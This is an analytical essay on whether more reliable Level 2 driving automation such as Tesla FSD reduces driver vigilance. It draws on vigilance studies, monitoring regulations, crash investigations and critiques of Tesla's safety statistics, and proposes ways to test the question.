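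People miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one, not because they become worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. When targets are frequent, people become more willing to report them, so they find more weapons but also stop more harmless bags. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that two common measures of detection ability are less valid than an alternative when the frequency of targets changes. A researcher who used them could mistake a greater willingness to report targets for a better ability to detect them. Greater willingness to take over would probably still be good for drivers, since an unnecessary takeover is usually much less harmful than a missed failure.

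Planted targets do not stop vigilance from declining over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which checkpoint screeners became worse at detecting the fake weapons after only ten minutes when their workload was high.

It is also hard to tell whether the fakes help screeners find real weapons. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that many airports use the fakes to measure how well screeners detect threats. Real threats are too rare to provide a separate score. A screener could become very good at spotting the stored pictures without improving as much at finding weapons that aren't in the library.

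### Failures shown in training

Another option is to show people failures before they start relying on a system. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the aid failing during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, but they still didn't check everything they needed to.

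Companies that test automated vehicles also plant faults to train their test drivers. On a closed track, an instructor makes the car steer, brake or accelerate wrongly without warning, and the driver practises catching the error. Buyers of Level 2 cars usually get no such practice, although a short simulator session would be cheap and put nobody at risk. It might also work better than reading the manual, since Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers forget limits they have read about but never experienced.

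The effect of training may not last, however. Under the learning rule used earlier, a few weeks of trouble-free commuting would remove most of the expectation of failure that training created. A test driver can repeat the training every few months, but an owner who trained once would drive for years without repeating it. Training also covers only the failures the instructor thought of.

### Planting faults in traffic

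To keep reminding owners, a car would have to stage faults on the road. It might drift slowly towards a lane marking, wait for the driver to correct it, and steer back if the driver did nothing.

A small extension of the break-even model shows when this could help. Suppose that planted faults make the driver face N times as many failures as the real ones alone, and that the miss probability falls with the total number as before. Let s be the chance that a planted fault ends in a crash if the driver misses it. Planting then multiplies the crash rate by

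N^(−k) × (1 + s × (N − 1))

The first part is the gain from greater attention, and the rest is the danger of the planted faults. If s is 0, as with a fake weapon, planting helps whenever k is above 0. If s is 1, a planted fault is as dangerous as a real one, and planting helps only if k is above 1, the same condition under which a less reliable car is safer. Planted faults are therefore much better than real ones if the car can make them nearly harmless.

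With k = 0.3 and 99 planted faults for every real one, the share of faults that drivers miss would fall to about a quarter of its previous level. The crash rate would fall only if s were below about 3 per cent. A car that drifts gently on purpose could probably keep s well below that, because it would be programmed to steer back. But the driver might turn the wheel too far, or a motorcyclist might be alongside. Unlike an image planted on a screen, the test could also endanger passengers and other motorists, who had not agreed to it.

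The more serious difficulty is that the deadliest failures are the hardest to fake. An X-ray machine can add an image of a bomb to a scan as easily as an image of a penknife. To imitate a failure to brake for a stationary lorry, a car would have to approach a real lorry and delay braking, which leaves little room for error. A carmaker would therefore plant mild drifts on clear, empty roads. If drivers learn a system one situation at a time, as Koopman expects, they would get better at catching those drifts but not the deadliest failures.

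Drivers who knew about the tests might also mistake a real failure for a planted one and wait for the car to correct it. Others might stop using the system, like the Tesla driver who gave it up for a month after it braked suddenly. A scare also may not keep drivers alert for long. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, propose a model in which a distracted driver who almost runs off the road pays very close attention for a while, then returns to a normal level of attention and eventually drops below it. They did not test that part of the model, but if it is right, a badly timed planted fault could leave the driver less attentive than before.

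### Giving the task back for a while

A system can also keep people in practice without adding failures, by handing them some of the work. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using the flight simulation with the engine gauges. Participants worked three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got the task back. A comparison group had automation throughout.

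All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The manual work took up only ten of the 90 minutes, and the result suggests that a person can regain alertness without the automation becoming any worse.

But taking over the gauges was very good practice for supervising them. If the pointers went wrong as often as in the earlier experiments, participants handled 16 faults in those ten minutes, compared with the few that the automation missed, so the manual period also gave them frequent targets, which had helped Wolfe's volunteers. Ten minutes of steering by hand would keep a driver's skills fresh and their eyes on the traffic, but wouldn't show them how the automation fails.

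Cooper and colleagues' commuters drove without automation one day a week, which came close to testing this on the road, but the study had no comparison group that used automation every day. Forced handovers would also need careful timing, because drivers in Gershon and colleagues' study kept looking down at the instrument panel when the automation switched itself off.

### Steering along with the car

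Some Level 2 systems always leave the driver some control through cooperative steering, which allows small adjustments within the lane without switching the system off. In other systems, any such adjustment ends the assistance, so a driver who moves slightly away from a lorry must then switch it back on. That gives drivers a reason not to steer, even when they would prefer a different position in the lane.

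In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that small differences in design can nudge drivers towards safer habits. This fits Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which drivers handled a dangerous failure better when the car did less of the driving. Letting the driver steer together with the car also avoids a sudden handover.

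According to IIHS, most drivers believe their own system works this way. A driver who is wrong about that could switch the system off by nudging the wheel, not notice, and assume the car is still steering. Cooperative steering also helps more with some failures than with others. A driver with a hand on the wheel is well placed to stop a drift towards a barrier, but no better prepared to brake for an obstacle the car hasn't detected.

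### Checking eyes and hands

Most carmakers instead leave the driving to the automation and monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives escalating warnings, and some cars eventually lock the driver out of the automation.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out such a sequence for Level 2 cars. The table shows the latest time the regulation's original version allows for each step at speeds above 10 km/h. A car may act sooner or skip steps.

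| Step | After hands leave the wheel | After eyes leave the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver's eyes are on the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 10 seconds after the first request | 8 seconds |
| Alert to take control immediately | No such step | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 10 seconds after the stronger request | 18 seconds |

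If a driver fails to respond in this way more than once, the system must stay off until the car is restarted.

These limits catch a driver who has fallen asleep or is absorbed in a phone, but they leave enough time for a failure to cause a crash. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 156 metres in 5 seconds. In the Mountain View crash, the car hit the barrier 5.9 seconds after it began to steer wrongly. If a driver had looked away just as the steering error began, the first request could have come with less than a second left. Monitoring helps mainly by making long glances away from the road rarer. Warnings may only partly achieve that, since new Autopilot users triggered more reminders after a month than in their first week.

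Eye tracking also can't show whether drivers understand what they see. In the test-track experiments, some drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. Suppose drivers are looking away during a fifth of a car's failures and miss 90 per cent of those. If they miss 28 per cent of the rest, as in the test-track experiments, they miss about 40 per cent in total. A monitor that kept their eyes on the road at all times would reduce this to 28 per cent, so about seven tenths of the misses would remain.

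Researchers are also trying to measure drivers' mental state. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' heart rhythm, skin conductance and brain activity in a simulator. The drivers took over from the automation while holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. The hazard they had to avoid affected their driving more than the mental tasks did, with pedestrians leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene. If this holds on the road, a car that could detect when a driver's mind was wandering would still miss much of what determines how well the driver copes.

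The monitoring can fail too. Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three Tesla Model 3s in North Carolina in 2020 and tested them on a highway and a closed track. The cars were sometimes late to alert a driver whose hands were off the wheel, and their performance varied greatly, even between runs in the same car. They did best on a series of extreme curves, which looked like the hardest test, and worst on seemingly simple tests such as detecting that the car was leaving its lane. We can't tell from three cars with old software how often today's systems fail in this way. But a driver who relies on warnings is trusting one more automated system, and can't easily tell when it isn't working.

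### The ratings and rules in late 2026

None of the main safety schemes encourages carmakers to leave failures unfixed, but they differ in how they treat the relationship between a car's capability and the driver's attention.

IIHS rates a system's safeguards, not how well it drives. The rating has seven categories, including driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures and cooperative steering, according to the Cars.com article *Study most automaker partial automation driving systems need improvements*. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* explains that a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and their hands to earn the top rating, "good". When it announced the programme, IIHS (2022) wanted drivers' hands to be on the wheel or ready to grab it, so it did not rule out hands-free driving.

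The institute sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and regards it as a convenience that can let attention wander, so it gives a car no credit for failing rarely. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. This approach makes sense if safeguards can keep m low whatever the failure rate, but the ratings don't test whether drivers of a highly rated car catch more failures.

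Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, scores both a car's driving assistance and driver engagement. Its *Assisted Driving* protocol lists a "balance principle" and, under driver engagement, information for buyers, driver monitoring and collaboration between driver and car. For its first grades, in 2020, Euro NCAP took the lower of the two scores and added a separate score for safety in an emergency. The Mercedes GLE came first with 174 points out of 200, according to Carmudi's *Euro NCAP begins testing driver-assist technologies*.

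Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for engagement. Only the lower of these scores counted towards its total of 131, which included 95 points for emergencies. Raising its assistance score to 100 would therefore have gained it nothing. Euro NCAP assumed that better assistance is worth little without an engaged driver, but a carmaker couldn't improve its grade by making the assistance worse.

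Driver monitoring now also affects Euro NCAP's main star rating. Under the 2026 rules, a car needs continuous eye and head tracking for the top scores, and its assistance systems must adjust their sensitivity based on what the tracking finds, according to The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP unveils major 2026 safety testing protocols*. A car could, for instance, warn a distracted driver of a collision sooner than an attentive one, so the tracking can be useful even when the car can't restore the driver's attention.

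In the introduction to UN Regulation 171, UNECE expects drivers to trust a better system more and to supervise it less over time. The imperfection hypothesis starts from the same premise, but UNECE's remedy is to require the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to warn the driver when it approaches a limit it can detect. Manufacturers must document the limits the car can't detect and justify why these don't make it unsafe. They may also let drivers make small steering corrections, for example around a pothole. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.

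*EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that the EU now requires every new car to warn distracted drivers, whether or not it has partial automation. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come once the driver has looked away for 3.5 seconds, according to the North Macedonian news report *Од денеска, сите нови автомобили во ЕУ мора да имаат дополнителни системи* (Republika, 2026). The original Regulation 171 set a longer limit of 5 seconds for drivers supervising automation, even though these are the drivers UNECE expects to stop paying attention.

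In June 2026, UN delegates adopted a further revision of Regulation 171, the 02 series (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It strengthens driver monitoring but also lets the car do more, including starting manoeuvres by itself away from highways. Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025). The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber expected this one to apply from January 2027 (*Tesla FSD için Avrupa’da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor*).

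The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to the draft in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). It argued that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that a driver who is looking ahead isn't necessarily ready to act. Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new features would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026).

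China's delegate asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the revision replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations. So the regulators were extending what Level 2 cars may do before they had an answer to China's question.

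Tesla's supervised driving system is the most prominent case still awaiting an EU-wide decision. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 for hands-off driving, with a cabin camera checking that drivers keep their eyes on the road, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. France has raised concerns about speeding and drivers' attention. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the EU meeting expected to consider approval has moved to 15 December.

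## Drivers of systems that rarely fail, 2024 to 2026

Tesla wants the EU to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the successor to FSD Beta. Drivers in the 2022 interviews compared using FSD Beta to babysitting. Current versions of FSD need far less help in cities and on highways, but the system is still Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. This improvement is the closest thing to a large-scale test of the imperfection hypothesis, though it wasn't designed as one. If frequent failures kept FSD Beta's drivers attentive, as the hypothesis implies, drivers should be watching the improved system less closely.

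### How often the driver still has to step in

AMCI Testing, an independent car-testing firm, drove FSD version 14.3.4 for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather. In July, AMCI Testing (2026) praised the car's control and lane positioning but reported some glitches and several navigation errors that it considered unacceptable. It did not say how often its drivers intervened. The firm's director, Guy Mangiamele, said in remarks quoted in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that it might take 500 or 1,000 miles, but FSD would get something wrong at some point.

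A test of 1,000 miles is too short to check that guess. If a system fails once every 1,000 miles on average, a test of that length has a 37 per cent chance of including no failures. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to record about 100 failures, which would take about 100,000 miles of driving.

Still, FSD has probably improved greatly since FSD Beta. One driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile trip in 2022, or about four per mile. If Mangiamele's lower guess is right, FSD now errs about 2,000 times less often. Some of the 43 disengagements may have only reflected the driver's preferences, but even if just one in ten prevented harm, failures would now be about 200 times rarer.

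The failure rate also depends on the roads and on what counts as a failure. A Belgian road-safety group tested FSD around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). On those streets, a driver who wanted to obey the law would have to intervene often. But speeding may do little to keep drivers alert, because someone who usually drives at 40 in a 30 zone might not notice the car's mistake.

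More dangerous failures also remain. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* draws on interviews with nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video from customers' cars. Some had seen cars on FSD fail to brake on freeway off-ramps, and two had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. The employees saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them, so their accounts can't show how often such failures happen, but they do suggest that drivers still catch some of them.

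It is less clear how much owners use the system. The headline of TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) is based on one full-time Uber driver's estimate of his own use. He is not a typical owner, so his figure can't fairly be compared with the MIT drivers' use of Autopilot.

Owners seem to use FSD more in towns than they did a year ago. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, cites Tesla's own reports as showing that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year.

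### Drivers who appear to be asleep

In 2026, NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, cited the count in a 9 September letter to the US transport secretary (*Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). If videos kept appearing at that year's rate, the 2026 total would be about 25, nearly as many as the 26 from all earlier years.

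The Russian-language article *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026) reports that NBC also found 13 drivers in California who had been fined for such behaviour. One Californian owner admitted to sleeping with FSD on and explained that the system had got better. This is what the imperfection hypothesis predicts. But he had decided that he no longer needed to supervise the car, whereas people in laboratory experiments lose their vigilance gradually.

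The number of videos is a poor measure of how many drivers sleep. Some drivers film themselves to attract attention online, as Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* points out, so the count depends partly on how popular such videos are. Some drivers only look asleep. According to InsideEVs, one woman who posted a clip of herself apparently sleeping told commenters that her eyes were open. It can also be unclear which system was on. Carscoops could not tell whether a sleeping driver in a Model X was using FSD or the older Autopilot.

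A more reliable system also makes sleeping drivers easier to film, even if no more of them fall asleep, because they can sleep for longer and other motorists have more time to notice them. Someone who dozes for 20 minutes at 65 miles per hour travels about 22 miles. If any failure ends the nap, the driver has a 19 per cent chance of sleeping through to the end in a car that fails once every 13 miles on average, and a 96 per cent chance in one that fails once every 500 miles. In an ordinary car, a driver who nods off soon wakes up or crashes.

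People also slept in Teslas when the system was much less capable. In January 2018, police found a driver passed out on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge who said his car had been on Autopilot. His blood alcohol was more than twice the legal limit, according to KGTV's *Tesla sedan hits fire truck during self-driving test in Los Angeles*. Frequent mistakes by the car can't keep a driver alert if he is too drunk to notice them. Fortune (2018) describes another arrest that November, of a man found asleep in a Tesla that police suspected was driving itself.

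Tiredness can have the same effect. In *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026), Eric Secrist, a full-time Uber driver in Wyoming, said he had accidentally dozed off with FSD on during long drives home. He might have been just as tired in an ordinary car. But some of the drivers interviewed in 2022 had switched FSD Beta off when tired because it needed close supervision. If drivers no longer feel they have to do that with a more reliable system, more of them will be sleepy while using it, even if well-rested drivers are as attentive as before.

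Tesla may have encouraged this. Krishnamoorthi's letter cites a WIRED report that, after a 2025 software update, Teslas began showing the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". He objected that the message invites drivers to use the system when they are less able to supervise it.

Tesla also changed how it monitors drivers, from requiring regular pressure on the steering wheel in older versions of FSD to relying mainly on a cabin camera in newer ones. According to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, camera-based monitoring doesn't work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have put a doll's head or a photograph in front of the camera. Elon Musk has also said that version 14.3.3 warns drivers less, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).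 Some drivers may be looking away more because the car warns them less.

### Krikorian's crash and his argument

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used to run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained people to step in when a test car made a mistake. His *Atlantic* article *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes how his own Tesla crashed while FSD was driving.

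Uber's former self-driving chief crashed his Tesla while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*. He was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, a drive he had done hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. He tried to take control, but the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, his children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off. According to a summary by the news site Briefly, he had first used FSD on highways and gradually extended it to local roads, although he understood how such systems fail.

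Krikorian blames the requirement that people supervise a machine that rarely seems to need it. "A machine that constantly fails keeps you sharp," he writes in a passage quoted in Techyes' *Uber’s former head of self-driving almost died using Tesla’s FSD*. He argues that a perfect machine needs no supervision, so the danger lies in one that is almost perfect, which falls in the danger zone of the break-even model.

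His crash is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. He had his hands on the wheel, according to Tech Times, and he did react. If the car jerked towards the wall as abruptly as he describes, even an alert driver might have reacted too late. Koopman would class such a jerk as a design defect, and a less reliable car would presumably have more of them.

A machine that constantly fails isn't necessarily safer either. Suppose FSD now fails once every 500 miles and drivers miss one failure in ten, so they miss one every 5,000 miles. If a car fails four times per mile, as FSD Beta may have done, its drivers could miss only one failure in 20,000 to do as well. If it fails once every 13 miles, which is how often Autopilot drivers met a tricky situation in the MIT study, they could miss one in 385. The MIT drivers may have been that good, since the study's upper limit for late responses was somewhere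 between 1 in 130 and 1 in 2,900, depending on which cases count. So Krikorian could be right about a moderately unreliable car, but he is very unlikely to be right about one that fails constantly.

### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones while it investigated an earlier fatal crash. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

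When Digital Trends described the case, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on at the moment of impact. The main evidence was the driver's statement, and a driver who has just hit a police car may have a reason to blame the software. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on.

If his account is true, FSD failed to respond to the closure and the monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time. But that wouldn't show that drivers have become less attentive, because Tesla drivers using Autopilot, a less capable system, had been hitting brightly lit emergency vehicles for years. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into 11 such crashes in 2021. Where video was available, investigators found that drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles about eight seconds before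 impact on average, according to Fortune (2022). A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 230 metres in that time.

### Failures in fog and glare

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD and examines whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, or NHTSA can close it without finding a defect.

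The inquiry involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA found that FSD had not detected the poor visibility, or had alerted the driver only just before impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes, Newsday reports. Tesla also acknowledged that it may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data. NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information in July, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Demands Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' Doc* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories.

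EA26002 is about the car, so it doesn't show whether drivers have become less attentive. But it concerns the kind of failure for which attention matters most. A driver who is watching the road can see the fog, but one who has come to rely on warnings may assume the cameras still have a clear view if no warning appears.

An average failure rate can obscure this risk. Suppose a car drives 1 per cent of its miles in poor visibility and fails once every 20 miles there, compared with once every 1,000 miles elsewhere. It fails about once every 670 miles overall, but a third of its failures happen in that 1 per cent. An owner could drive for months in clear weather, conclude that the car hardly ever needs help, and then enter fog, where it fails 50 times as often. AMCI tested in fair weather, so its results could not show such a difference.

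### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla responds to worries about inattentive drivers by saying that cars using FSD crash less. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, claimed in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Musk later showed shareholders a chart claiming 85 per cent fewer crashes. If such figures were sound, they would be more useful than videos, because crashes per mile reflect both the car's failures and how well drivers catch them.

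Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten said it amounted to misleading marketing. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag inflated, but it compared them with a national figure for all crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are too minor to trigger an airbag. Reuters found that this mismatch alone overstated the safety claim by a factor of three. Correcting it would reduce "ten times safer" to about 3.3 times.

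Tesla also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many recent safety features. Koopman told Reuters that any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old one. Part of the remaining advantage therefore comes from Tesla's cars being newer, not from FSD. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that called Tesla's statistics misleading and incomplete.

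The imperfection hypothesis is about how drivers respond as the same system improves, so even a sound comparison with other cars wouldn't test it. Motorhead's figures come closer to a test because they compare 2026 with 2025. From January to September, crashes in which an airbag inflated rose by 160 per cent on highways, to 536, and by 186 per cent on other roads, to 414. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

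The shift towards city driving can't explain the increase in highway crashes, since highways' share of the miles fell from 64 to 58 per cent. For the highway crash rate to have stayed the same, total FSD miles would have to have grown almost 2.9 times. If they grew by less and the software was also improving, the share of failures that drivers missed must have risen enough to outweigh the improvement. In the break-even model, that means k is above 1, where a less reliable system would be safer.

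But the comparison doesn't establish that drivers became less attentive. Motorhead's chart counts crashes with any of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, while the mileage shares are for FSD alone. The crash reports can also include collisions that another driver caused. And if many inexperienced drivers started using FSD in 2026, crashes per mile could have risen without any individual driver becoming less attentive.

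Counting only crashes that happen with the system on can also make it look safer than it is. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years when he drove into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops, he told reporters that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming FSD was on. Such a count would exclude his crash, although his trust in the system contributed to it.

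### Separating better software from everything else that changed

As FSD became more reliable, several other things that affect drivers' attention also changed. In April 2024, Tesla halved the monthly price in the United States from $199 to $99, which probably attracted people who were less interested in how the system works than the enthusiasts who had tested FSD Beta. Tesla also relaxed its reminders to pay attention. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while driving, and drivers may have believed him. Any of these changes could have made drivers less attentive even if the software had not improved.

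The explanations would leave different traces in data on drivers and their cars.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers watch a better system less | The same person looks away more after an update, on the same roads and with the same reminders | Gaze records for each driver, road and software version |
| More people use FSD | Videos and crashes increase, but not per mile | Miles and active drivers each month |
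| Cheaper subscriptions attract less careful drivers | New subscribers look away more from the start, while earlier ones don't change | Gaze records by date of first use |
| The car gives fewer reminders | Drivers look away more when the reminders change, even if failures don't become rarer | Reminder settings for each version |
| Tired people choose to use FSD | Drivers show signs of drowsiness before switching it on | Camera records from the minutes before FSD starts |

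Tesla is in the best position to collect these data, since its cabin camera already tracks drivers' eyes and heads. It could release an improved version of FSD to a random half of its drivers a few weeks before the rest and leave the reminders unchanged for everyone. If the change in how much a driver looks away has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across drivers, researchers would need about 1,600 drivers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between the groups. The total of about 3,200 is a tiny fraction of FSD users, but many times the roughly 230 drivers in Virginia Tech's recordings of Level 2 cars.

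Gaze records would have gaps because the camera can't track the eyes of a driver in sunglasses. The drivers missing from these records would probably include some of the least attentive, such as the one filmed in British Columbia in July 2026, apparently asleep in large sunglasses at about 100 km/h. Researchers would have to report how often the camera couldn't track the driver's eyes, as well as where the driver looked when it could.

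Other carmakers' systems could provide a second test. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, plans a hands-free Level 2 system that can drive from point to point on any well-marked street, much like FSD. Its first version may well fail more often than FSD, which Tesla has refined for years. But Rivian's owners, reminders and marketing will also differ from Tesla's, so comparing the two companies' customers would reveal little about how reliability affects attention. Researchers could instead lend both cars to the same people in random order, have them drive the same streets for several weeks in each, and record their gaze with the same independent camera.
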